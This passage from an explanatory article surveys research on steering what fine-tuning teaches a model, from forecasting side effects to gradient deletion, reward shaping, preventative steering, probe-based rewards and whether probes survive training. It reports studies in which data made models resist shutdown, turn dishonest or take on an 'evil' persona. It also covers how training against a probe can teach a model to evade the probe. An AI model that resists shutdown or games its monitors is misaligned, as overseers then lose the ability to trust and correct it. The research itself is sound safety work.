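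However, one of the predictions behind this result was wrong. The "almost equal" sequences were supposed to make counting require more precise weights, but they lowered the coefficient for both rules, especially nesting. The models still shifted towards nesting, but for a different reason than predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the linear equation to hold.

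The method also needed trained models that had already learned each rule. To use it against flattery, a developer might first have to train some models that flatter and some that don't. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment also took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times as many as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, since the compute needed for training grows faster than the compute needed for the measurements. They also suggest training a second model to estimate susceptibilities with less compute.

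Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), an independent group at UCLA, tested some of the underlying theory on a larger model, Pythia-1B. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* tracks how the model learned to match brackets over 154 training checkpoints. For each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs, it compares how tightly the task constrained the weights with how much removing the part changed the output. Changes in the two measures had a median correlation of 0.51, but this mostly reflected a trend shared by the whole model, so the result only modestly supports using such measurements to tell which part is changing.

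Ji and colleagues also criticise the usual way of sampling altered copies. With standard settings, the method moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. When the settings were strict enough to prevent this, they almost entirely determined the result. Other researchers have applied related methods to models with up to 9 billion parameters, so the measurements are possible at that size, but their meaning is less clear. Wang and Murfet checked the predictions in their patterning experiments by retraining, so those experiments don't depend on how the measurements are interpreted.

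### Forecasting by reading the data

A developer could also ask a person or a language model to read the data and guess how training on it will change the model. This needs no access to the model's internals and is the obvious baseline for the other methods.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, and the University of California, Berkeley, measured how well such predictions work. They built an automated search for small fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. The search produced 6,575 datasets, most with about 150 examples. One contained everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with a stream of apologies. Such side effects also occur by accident, and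 Ye and colleagues mention a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

In a test on 64 of these datasets, machine learning researchers had to choose which of the eight behaviours each one would cause. Many datasets caused several, and any of them counted as correct:

| Forecaster | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour the search had aimed for |
|---|---|---|
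| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| 21 machine learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The first column overstates the forecasters' skill. About 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave it when it missed the intended behaviour. The second column is a better measure of skill, and GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than the researchers on it.

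Across the full collection, three versions of GPT-5.6 all failed to pick the intended behaviour for 20% of the datasets. That rate would probably be lower for ordinary data, because the search favoured datasets that fooled other language models. Still, it shows that a careful reader can miss harmful side effects.

Looking inside the model might help most in exactly these cases. Ye and colleagues found the datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then trained five other models on them. When the language models had correctly predicted a side effect, it appeared in all five models 84% of the time. When none of them had predicted it, the figure was 53%. The hardest side effects to predict therefore seem to depend more on the particular model, and nobody can learn about the model by reading the data. (Some side effects also failed to appear when the team repeated the training, which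 limits any kind of forecast.)

It isn't clear that the feature-based forecasts would catch them, though. Comparing preferred and rejected answers reveals only concepts that appear in the answers, and Goodfire's gradient score is zero for any feature that never activates on the training text. If the everyday questions never activate a "distress" feature, neither method would predict that the model will become distressed when criticised. Susceptibilities are better suited to this in principle, since the data in the bracket experiment never displayed the behaviour it caused, but they take far more computation. Ye and colleagues have released their datasets, so researchers could now compare all these methods on them.

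For now, it makes sense to start with a language model's forecast, which takes little compute and is fairly accurate, and to add feature comparisons for large preference datasets that nobody can read in full. A forecast can be useful even if it is often wrong, because developers can test for the behaviours it predicts. DPO on Dolci made little difference to scores on general sycophancy benchmarks, so a developer who ran only those would have missed the flattery about physics, which Bhalla and colleagues found by following up a forecast.

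## Choosing which concepts a training run learns

Suppose a dataset is forecast to teach a model both maths and pirate speech, but the developer wants only the maths. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient and training on what is left usually seems to fail, because the data still rewards pirate speech and the model learns it another way. More promising methods change what the data rewards. In Goodfire's tests, these methods worked fairly well on broad habits but had little effect on narrow ones.

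### Deleting a concept from the gradient

Goodfire's essay on intentional design claims that deletion fails but gives no data. Some evidence came two months later from a team at Goodfire and MATS. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on cruel and manipulative answers, which gave it an "evil" persona. They represented the trait by a persona vector, a steering vector computed from evil and non-evil answers. They then changed the part of the gradient that lies along this vector, at every layer and token, and had a language model score the results for evil from 0 to 100:

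| Gradient along the "evil" vector | Trained on evil answers | Trained on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| Forced to weaken the trait | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Forced to strengthen the trait | 96.1 | 97.7 |

Removing this part of the gradient made almost no difference. The vector clearly matters, since forcing the gradient in either direction along it had huge effects, while forcing it along a random direction had none. But a developer can't just force the gradient to weaken the trait, because doing so for more than one pass through the data made the model incoherent.

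*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar failure. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a model picks up from training on a narrow kind of bad data. Preventing the weights from changing along a set of persona directions left the rate of misaligned answers at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction.

In the small transformer from the first section, blocking the gradient on the "Paris" score did not stop training from lowering the "London" score. Freezing a weight can fail in the same way. If the developer freezes the neuron's output weight at 0.5, training can instead raise its input weight from 1 to 1.2, and the neuron still adds 1.2 to the score for "Paris".

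The experiments support the claim that deletion fails more strongly than they support this explanation, because the scores don't show which other route the model took. The persona vector may also have captured only part of the trait, so the model could have learned the rest without needing another route. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) proposes studying the question in a two-layer linear network. Researchers project a concept out of the network's activations, so that training can bring the concept back only by restoring it elsewhere.

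Deleting the persona directions from the activations throughout training, not just from the weight updates, completely prevented emergent misalignment. But the model then failed to learn the narrow task the data was supposed to teach.

Deletion can work in some settings. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), a small network trained on handwritten digits picked up a trait from another network while learning to imitate its outputs. Removing the part of the gradient that also strengthened the trait largely stopped this. The researchers computed that part from a loss that measured the trait directly, using the network's current weights, so it could track the trait as the network changed. The network may also not have needed the trait to imitate the outputs. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) applies a related method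 to language models, estimating a hidden trait's share of a fine-tuning update by comparing several datasets from the same teacher model, then subtracting that share. Both methods target traits that a model picks up by accident, whereas a model trained on pirate-speak has to talk like a pirate to predict the text.

### Subtracting the concept from the reward

Bhalla and colleagues start from the usual goal of post-training, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to some prompt, and r(y) the reward for that answer. Training looks for new probabilities π that maximise

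$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one, and β sets how much it counts. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This means that r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

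$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose a bold answer and a plain answer are equally good and each start with a probability of 50%, but the preference data favours bold, which gives the bold answer a stray reward of 1. If β is 0.5, the bold answer's probability is multiplied by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, and the plain answer's by 1. After rescaling, the bold answer has a probability of 7.4/8.4, or 88%. Subtracting the stray reward makes both multipliers 1 and returns the bold answer to 50%.

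If the reward is a sum of separate terms for separate concepts, subtracting one term doesn't change the effect of the others. For example, suppose accurate answers also start at 50% and earn a reward of 1. Training raises them to 88% too, and they stay at 88% when the developer subtracts the reward for bold.

Deleting a direction from the gradient while training on the unchanged data leaves the stray reward in place, so the best solution still has 88% bold. The subtraction changes the best solution itself, so training doesn't favor solutions that work around it.

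The formula is a limited guide to real training because it describes the best possible result for each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for every prompt and its training stops before it reaches the optimum. The formula also doesn't include a way for a developer to measure the stray reward.

### Four ways to subtract it

Reward shaping is the most literal version. The developer scores each answer for the unwanted concept, for example with a probe or an SAE feature, and subtracts a multiple λ of that score from the reward. DPO has no explicit reward, so Bhalla and colleagues put the correction into its loss:

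$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta+\lambda(s^+-s^-)\big)$$

Here Δ measures how far training has already shifted the model towards the preferred answer, s⁺ and s⁻ are the concept scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At the start Δ is 0, and without the correction every pair pushes the model with a strength of 0.5. If λ is 2 and only the preferred answer is bold, the strength falls to 0.12. If only the rejected answer is bold, it rises to 0.88. The model therefore learns less from pairs that favour bold and more from pairs that favour plain text. A negative λ does the opposite and amplifies the concept.

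Inoculation prompting changes the starting model instead. During training, the developer adds a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "Use bold formatting heavily", and removes it afterwards. If the prompt already makes the model write bold-formatted answers 88% of the time, training on the data does not change that rate, and the model goes back to 50% when the prompt is removed.

The prompt can also overshoot. If it makes the model 95% bold, training has to reduce the odds of bold from 19 to 7.4 to match the data. If the same proportional reduction carries over when the prompt is removed, the odds fall from 1 to 0.39, which lowers the probability of bold from 50% to 28%.

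Steering during training works in much the same way, except that the developer adds a vector to the activations instead of using a prompt. The developer adds the "evil" vector to prevent the model from becoming evil. The vector supplies the trait during training, so the weights don't need to change to produce it.

Data filtering removes the examples, or the individual tokens, that reward the unwanted concept. It needs no change to the training method, but it can only remove training signal, whereas the other three methods can be strengthened until the model learns the opposite of what it would normally learn from the data.

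### Preventative steering and inoculation prompts

The 2025 paper *Persona Vectors* introduced steering during training under the name "preventative steering". Teaching a model new facts often makes it hallucinate more, and *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) tested the method on this side effect. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 recent facts, each phrased in 20 ways, raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more.

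Researchers tried two ways of using a hallucination vector to bring a model's hallucinations back to their original level. Subtracting the vector from the finished model lowered accuracy on the new facts it had been taught to 37%. Adding the vector during training, which is called preventative steering, gave 79% accuracy and largely preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When the training data taught no bad habits, preventative steering still reduced hallucination and sycophancy to nearly zero and hardly affected MMLU scores.

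Grant and colleagues compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting on the "evil" data. To measure the collateral damage, they rewrote every training answer in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective method should let through:

| Training | "Evil" score | Text in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8% |
| Inoculation prompts | 31.5 | 54.8% |

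Neither method was very selective at these strengths. Each removed about 60% of the unwanted trait and about half of the harmless one. Stronger settings blocked the evil persona almost completely, but they also blocked the capitals. (The team trained on the prompts as well as the answers, which makes inoculation prompting less selective than usual.)

The two methods differ most when the model already has the trait. When a strongly evil model was trained further on evil data, preventative steering lowered its evil score by 61 points compared with the same training without a defence, while inoculation prompts drawn at random from a set of three lowered it by 0.7. A single fixed prompt did better, lowering the score by about 5 points on average in a milder case where steering lowered it by 28. Single prompts were also much better than the set of three at prevention in a test on sycophancy, where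 they kept the score to 5.6 on average, compared with 41.1 for the set and 94.1 without a defence.

Steering probably has a larger effect because it overshoots. Without a defence, the gradient pushed the model towards the evil vector. Inoculation prompts reduced that push almost to zero, while preventative steering reversed it. The prompts also made the training text easier to predict, as expected if they accounted for the trait. The steering vector did this only at low strengths, and made the text harder to predict at the strength the team used. But overshooting along the evil vector can't be the whole explanation, because steering still gave some protection when the team removed the part of the gradient along that vector.

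The push can be measured before training and roughly predicts which vectors will help. It correctly predicted that the "evil" vector would reduce sycophancy and that the sycophancy vector would do little to reduce evil. It was less reliable for predicting how well a defence would work. On Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation prompts shifted the gradient less than steering did, but the evil score was 0.9 with the prompts and 55.8 with steering.

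Good MMLU scores also don't rule out other side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), who have no apparent connection to Goodfire, measured how three models responded to harmful requests after fine-tuning with and without steering. Steering against hallucination cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark from 61% to 22% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 72% and 91% to about 5% on two Qwen models. The vector changed refusals more than hallucination, whose score stayed at 70% or above on all three models.

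That side effect was welcome, and it may partly have reversed the effect of the fine-tuning data, which seems to have made the models less likely to refuse. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less predictable effects. On the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark, while a second benchmark improved and a third did not change. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences could be noise. A developer who checked only sycophancy and MMLU would have missed the large differences as well as the small ones.

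### Planted traits and formatting habits

Bhalla and colleagues tested all four methods on Dolci, the preference dataset from the previous section. They first planted traits in it, such as excessive formality, overconfidence and a habit of using the word "goblin" in explanations. To plant a trait, they rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers to show it and added it to the preferred answer in about 5% of the DPO pairs.

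All four methods reduced the planted traits when the team applied them during DPO. Filtering individual tokens was less reliable for traits, such as overconfidence, that aren't tied to particular words. The test was favourable, though, because the team knew exactly which trait it had planted and its detectors were nearly perfect on held-out examples.

The next test used habits that models learn from Dolci alone: bold text, emoji, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes. The team tried to prevent one habit at a time, and counted all five each time with a text search. They reported how much of DPO's effect each method undid. If DPO raises the share of answers with bold from 20% to 60% and a method brings it down to 30%, the method has undone 75% of the increase.

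Token filtering and reward shaping did best overall, with little loss of accuracy on general benchmarks. But this comparison measured how much all the formatting habits fell when the team targeted just one of them, so a method ranked higher if it also reduced habits it wasn't aimed at. That would suit a developer who wants less formatting of every kind, but it would be an off-target effect for one who wants fewer emoji and still needs tables.

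Nearly every method had strong off-target effects, and their size depended on the tool used to detect the habit. A linear probe trained to find one habit behaved more like a general formatting detector, so filtering with it reduced the other habits too. Using SAE features had smaller off-target effects but also removed less of the targeted habit.

Feature splitting would explain both results. An SAE might have separate features for bold in headings, in lists and around keywords, and the team used only one feature for each habit. Suppose the stray reward of 1 for bold comes equally from these three uses. Subtracting one use's share leaves a reward of 0.67, and bold falls only from 88% to 79%. Tables are unaffected, because the feature doesn't respond to them. A probe for formatting in general could remove the whole reward for bold but would also remove some of the reward for tables. Grouping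 all the features for bold might remove the whole reward for bold without affecting tables, but the team left this for future work.

### Refusals in four models

Bhalla and colleagues tried to counter the loss of refusals by computing a refusal direction for each model before DPO and using it to score every answer in the preference data. For filtering, they dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer scored highest relative to the preferred one. For reward shaping, they used the same scores to amplify refusals.

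In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmful responses across several safety benchmarks, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 89 | 21.7 / 99 | 15.6 / 96 | 4.0 / 84 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 / 90 | 13.2 / 98 | 5.8 / 93 | 1.4 / 80 |
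| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90 | 14.3 / 100 | 5.1 / 98 | 3.4 / 96 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88 | 19.7 / 98 | 5.0 / 94 | 0.3 / 86 |

Bhalla and colleagues single out reward shaping as the best method, and it did reduce harmful responses the most. But it made three of the four models less willing to answer harmless requests than they had been before DPO. Filtering left all four models at least as safe as before DPO and more willing to help, so many developers might prefer it. Both methods kept general accuracy within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO. (For the smaller models, the team tried several settings of each method and reported the best.)

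The effect of steering depended heavily on which answers the team applied it to. On the 70-billion-parameter model, steering on the preferred answers during training reduced harmful responses only from 19.7% to 17.9%, while steering on the rejected answers reduced them to 8.8%. The model learned not to refuse from the rejected answers, so a vector that accounted for those refusals left the model less to unlearn. Steering on the preferred answers also weakened the refusal direction itself on most of the models, which the next section discusses. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the team dropped it from this experiment.

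### Four narrow behaviours

The last test covered the four narrow problems from the previous section:

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | With the best method | Share of the increase undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark a question comes from | 8% | 25% | 23% (reward shaping) | 12% |
| Taboo fan fiction (average score for its typical tropes) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 (keyword filter) | 7% |
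| Invented links on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 (web address filter) | 15% |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 (reward shaping) | 44% |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. The physics improvement was proportionally larger, but the team tested each behaviour on only 100 prompts.

The method that worked on links was a text search, which used no interpretability. It removed 9,732 preference pairs with web addresses in the preferred answer, and it did better than reward shaping with a learned direction. The model still invented 354 links, nearly ten times as many as before DPO, so most of its tendency to invent links must have come from something other than the pairs with links in the preferred answer.

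### Correlated concepts and sparse signal

The derivation assumed that each concept has its own separate term in the reward. But the detector for bold might also add half a point for accuracy, perhaps because careful answers tend to be well formatted. In the earlier example, subtracting its score would still return bold to 50%, but it would also remove half the reward for accuracy, so the share of accurate answers would fall from 88% to 73%.

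This mistake can occur with any of the four methods. A filter drops accurate answers along with bold ones, and a steering vector computed from bold and plain answers may contain some accuracy. An inoculation prompt that asks for bold may also make the model more careful. Grant and colleagues' experiment with capital letters shows how large the effect can be, since the two traits were related only by appearing in the same answers.

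When the signal is sparse, the developer has the opposite problem and removes too little. Suppose only a tenth of the push towards flattering physics theories comes from pairs about physics, and the rest comes from thousands of pairs that reward warmth in general. With the same numbers as for bold, subtracting the physics part lowers flattery only from 88% to 86%. To lower it further, the developer would have to reduce warmth everywhere.

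Something like this seems to have happened with sycophancy. Bhalla and colleagues found little clearly sycophantic data in Dolci outside the physics pairs, and the model was already quite sycophantic before DPO. Stronger reward shaping brought sycophancy back down to roughly its pre-DPO level but no lower, and very high strengths reduced general accuracy.

Amplifying a trait was easier than removing one. Reward shaping made the model more playful, though the strongest setting reduced its average benchmark score by about 11 percentage points and its score on logic puzzles almost to zero. The team also made the model more poetic by applying the correction only to creative writing, about 2.4% of the pairs. Its general accuracy stayed within a percentage point of ordinary DPO, and its creative writing improved. Bhalla and colleagues take this as evidence that the data, rather than the method,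 caused the failures on narrow behaviours. I don't think this settles the matter, because adding a trait to a few thousand suitable examples is a different task from removing one whose sources are scattered.

One suggestion is for future methods to account for how concepts relate to each other. Bold is a kind of formatting, for example, so a developer could subtract only the part of the bold score that a general formatting score doesn't predict. This might reduce off-target effects, but it wouldn't help when the data contains too few examples to show which concept it rewards.

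### Which method to use

Filtering is a sensible first choice when particular examples or words are the source of the unwanted behavior. It is simple, works at any stage of training that uses a fixed dataset, and did well on refusals. Reward shaping is better when a habit is spread across the preference data, or when the developer wants to push a behavior further than the data does. The strength of the shaping is easy to adjust, but a developer should measure what else changes as it increases.

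Plain SFT has no rewards or preferred answers to adjust, so steering and inoculation prompts suit it better. A single fixed inoculation prompt is easier to try than steering because it doesn't require access to the model's activations. Steering is worth the extra work if the model already has the trait, provided the developer also checks for changes in refusals.

Labels on parts of the model add less at this stage than one might expect, because a text search can find bold text, emoji and web addresses, and a language model can check the data for concepts that no search can capture. For the poetic trait, Bhalla and colleagues used a language model to check all 259,922 pairs for creative writing.

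Labels are more useful for discovering that a dataset rewards something nobody thought to look for. They can also provide the score for every answer or token that reward shaping needs, and the refusal results show that such a score can work well. But Bhalla and colleagues didn't compare it with a filter or a reward based on a language model's reading of the same answers, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from looking inside the model.

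## Rewarding a model by its labelled features, and checking that the labels survive

Preference data exists before training starts, so a developer can read it and adjust what it rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and something has to score each one. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes to score the answers. They chose hallucination as their target because checking facts usually takes a language model with web search, which is expensive to run on every answer.

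If a probe's label is wrong, the reward will train the model to do the wrong thing. The training might also make a correct label wrong, which is what Goodfire's critics worry about most.

### How the reward works

The method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), uses four probes. Each can combine information from many tokens, so a "feature" here is whatever the probe extracts from the activations, which may not be a single direction. The team collected long factual answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the claims that could be checked and used web search to label which were false. The team trained the probes that detect errors on these labels.

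Suppose the model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1868. (The correct year is 1867.)

1. A localisation probe picks out "1868" as a claim that could be false.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination. If this is above a threshold, the claim goes to the next step.
3. In a separate context, the model chooses to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
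4. A frozen copy of the original model processes the response. A probe for corrections or one for retractions reads the copy's activations and estimates the probability that the response resolves the error.
5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The original model also judges, in words, whether the response is legible and on topic. The reward is the product of all three scores:

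$$R=\text{legibility}\times\text{relevance}\times p_{\text{probe}}$$

A clear, relevant correction with a probe score of 0.9 would earn a reward of 0.9, while a garbled one with a probe score of 0.95 but a legibility score of 0.1 would earn less than 0.1. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the team added a term that kept the model close to 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

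Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. The lower figure presumably leaves out the cost of the Gemini verdicts used to train the probes, but a developer pays for those only once.

### What the 58% contains

With everything switched on, the system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. For every 100 hallucinations by the original, the reduction breaks down as follows:

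| Stage | Reduction | Hallucinations left |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model writes without help | 10 | 90 |
| Corrections go into the text while the model is still writing | 35 | 55 |
| The corrections resolve errors already in the text | 13 | 42 |

Only the first 10 points come from the model hallucinating less, and this is a side effect, because the reward applied to corrections and not to the original answers. The 35 points come from what the model writes after its text includes a correction, which seems to make it more careful about later claims.

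When the team stored the corrections separately instead of inserting them in the text, the total reduction was 31%. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction when it had the same monitor and inserted its own corrections. So a good part of the benefit comes from interrupting the model at the right moment, which needs probes but no reinforcement learning. The 58% reduction also relies on generating 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and using the probes to help pick one, although a single candidate did only slightly worse.

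The monitor caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of those, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Out of every 100 hallucinations, about 12 were corrected, 20 retracted, 24 mishandled and 44 never flagged. Retractions count as successes, although they leave the reader without the right answer.

Prasad and colleagues checked several less welcome explanations for the improvement:

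- The trained model could have made fewer claims, but it averaged 63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6 before. With corrections in the text the average fell to 59.1, which is too small a drop to explain the 35 points.
- Training could have damaged other abilities. Nine of ten benchmark scores stayed within a point of the original's, while MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2.
- The answers could have become worse in ways that a count of errors misses. Gemini preferred the trained model's answer in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs, close to an even split.

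The team also generated up to 256 corrections for each hallucination and chose among them either with the probes or by asking Gemma to rate its own corrections from 1 to 10. The probes did nearly 15 percentage points better, so Gemma's activations seem to contain information that its ratings don't reflect. But the probes were trained on Gemini's verdicts, so some of the advantage may come from Gemini.

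A bigger weakness is that Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades. If it tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes will learn to accept it too, and the evaluation won't count it as an error. The team audited the grades by hand, which helps, but grades from a source that had no part in training the probes would be more convincing.

### Why critics object

Many safety researchers want to keep interpretability as a test of whether training worked. Suppose a probe flags 90% of dishonest models and 10% of honest ones. If a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and the probe doesn't flag it, they can lower their estimate of the chance that it is dishonest from 50% to 10%. Now suppose the developer trains the model until the probe no longer flags it. The model may have become honest, or it may only have stopped setting off the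 probe. If the probe doesn't flag the model in either case, the developer can't use the result to tell which happened.

Critics call this "the most forbidden technique", after the title of a 2025 post by Zvi Mowshowitz. The LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* applies the phrase to Goodfire's plans for intentional design and asks whether the company is managing the risk properly.

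Everyone already trains models on behaviour, and it isn't obvious why training on activations should be worse. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls singling out training on activations an isolated demand for rigour. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he argues that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and that only experiments can show which proxies are safe to use. The best answer, from a reply to Nanda's post, is that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations, while one who trains on activations has no earlier stage left to check.

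### Goodfire's replies

The first reply is the frozen copy. The probe reads the original model during training, so the trained model can't raise its reward by changing its own activations. Only the text it writes makes a difference. The probe and the frozen copy together are then much like an ordinary reward model, which also turns a text into a score. (Another comment under Nanda's post points out that a reward model is itself roughly a probe on the last layer.)

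Scoring with a frozen copy protects the trained model's activations from direct pressure, but the model could still learn to write corrections that the copy wrongly rates as accurate. The copy also isn't updated during training, so a true correction might get a low score if it relies on a fact the trained model learned later.

The second reply is that the reward doesn't oppose the gradient. Gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance, as Nanda puts it, so an intervention only has to be harder to break than the desired behaviour is to learn. Retracting a doubtful claim is easy to learn. The situation would be different if the training data directly rewarded the unwanted behaviour, as the answers in pirate-speak do.

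The third reply is to use separate tools for training and testing. In Goodfire's essay on intentional design, McGrath suggests SAEs, transcoders and weight decompositions for training, where every tool has to use little compute. Testing happens much less often, so it could use slower tools such as activation oracles and interpretability agents.

How much this helps depends on whether the tools miss the same problems. If two tools each miss 10% of problems and their failures are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they rest on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, they may miss the same 10%. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share such an assumption, and therefore places more hope in activation oracles, which are more flexible. The essay describes all these solutions as hypothetical. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast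 The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam and McGrath agreed that the methods are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

### Where the pressure goes

A participant in *goodfire and training on interpretability* replies that choosing among labelled components makes a difference only if the developer knows all of them and interprets them correctly. Otherwise the training pressure moves to parts that nobody has labelled or fully understood. Such parts always exist, including whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct.

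The argument is strongest when another part of the reward still encourages the unwanted behaviour. If a coding test rewards cheating and a probe penalises it, a model gets the most reward by cheating without triggering the probe. The hallucination experiment had no such conflict, because nothing in the reward favoured wrong answers. Its good result is therefore weak evidence about reward hacking, which does involve this conflict.

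Another participant in the thread partly defends rewards that depend on internal states. People feel compassion when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside its own model of the world. Compassion doesn't usually wear off with age, which suggests that such rewards can be stable. The participant thinks some ways of using such rewards would make safety worse, and that a theory of which ones work would be quite different from Goodfire's research.

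Nanda supports the research but doesn't claim that developers should use it on frontier models. Nanda worries least about harmless changes of style, such as stopping a model from filling its code with needless error handling, and more about using probes to make a model safe, because training against reward hacking might damage the ability to detect deception in general. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is good enough to be a reliable test, and trusts none of the existing lie detectors.

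One critic expects companies to adopt any useful method unless somebody has already shown that it damages monitoring, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed. Nanda replies that outside researchers could easily run the experiments that would reveal such damage. Commenters also disagree about how much time there is to do that. Nanda thinks that adding these methods to a frontier company's training systems would be very difficult, while another commenter estimates that it would take a few days.

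### Whether the probes still worked

Goodfire's essay reports that the hallucination probe still worked on the trained model after up to billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and calls this surprising. In the paper's measurements on the trained model, 85% to 88% of the claims the monitor flagged were real hallucinations, and the monitor caught 56% to 61% of all hallucinations. These figures would be more informative alongside the same measurements on the original model.

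They also come from the monitor's probes, which were under the least pressure from training. The monitor decided which claims the model had to reconsider, but training never rewarded or penalised the model for the monitor's scores. The reward came from the correction and retraction probes. When Prasad and colleagues ran these on the trained model's own activations, the probes selected good corrections about as reliably as they had on the frozen copy. That test used a single training run, and using the frozen copy had removed any direct incentive for the model to change its own activations. More relevantly, the success rate of the corrections, as graded by Gemini, rose over the course of training. If the model had mainly been learning to raise its probe scores, Gemini's grades should have stopped improving.

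Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen tried a riskier design in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The probe reads the model being trained, and the gradient passes through the probe. They found that a model can learn to satisfy a fixed probe without behaving any better, but that behaviour improved when they kept updating the probes during training. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with little or no loss of general ability.

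They then fitted new linear probes to the trained models and measured the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random example of the unwanted behaviour above a random example without it. The AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99 before training, and 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 to 0.89.

This is some evidence against one of Nanda's guesses, that repeatedly retraining a probe would eventually produce a model that no probe can read. But Nanda was thinking of much stronger optimisation. The main AUC figures were also measured on existing texts rather than the trained models' own answers, so they show that the models still represented harmfulness, but not that a probe would catch it in those answers. And a surviving label didn't guarantee good behaviour. The models trained on harmfulness rarely refused dangerous requests outright, and often reinterpreted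 them as innocent or produced disrupted text.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, compared training on probes with training that used no interpretability. They had Gemma-3-1B write several replies to toxic comments, then chose the preferred and rejected replies for DPO with either a text classifier or probes. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic. "Old probes" in this table are ones that the team had fitted before training and kept out of it:

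| What chose the pairs | Toxic replies after DPO | AUC of old probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The training that ignored the model's internals damaged the probes most. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs with a probe encourages the model to keep the distinction the probe relies on. A simpler explanation may be that the classifier also removed the most toxicity, which left the fewest toxic replies for fitting a new probe. The results are noisy and come from one run. With SFT, all the probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, whether or not the training had used a probe.

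Together, these studies suggest that probes often still work after moderate training on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They provide little evidence about larger models, longer training or cases where the reward strongly favours behaviour that the probe penalises. They also suggest that leaving interpretability out of the training isn't enough to keep labels accurate.

### The refusal vector that lost its effect

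The clearest damage so far was to a steering vector. After their experiments on refusals, Bhalla and colleagues added the refusal vector to the trained models at various strengths and measured how often the models refused. The vector now had less effect in models that had trained with it on the preferred answers.

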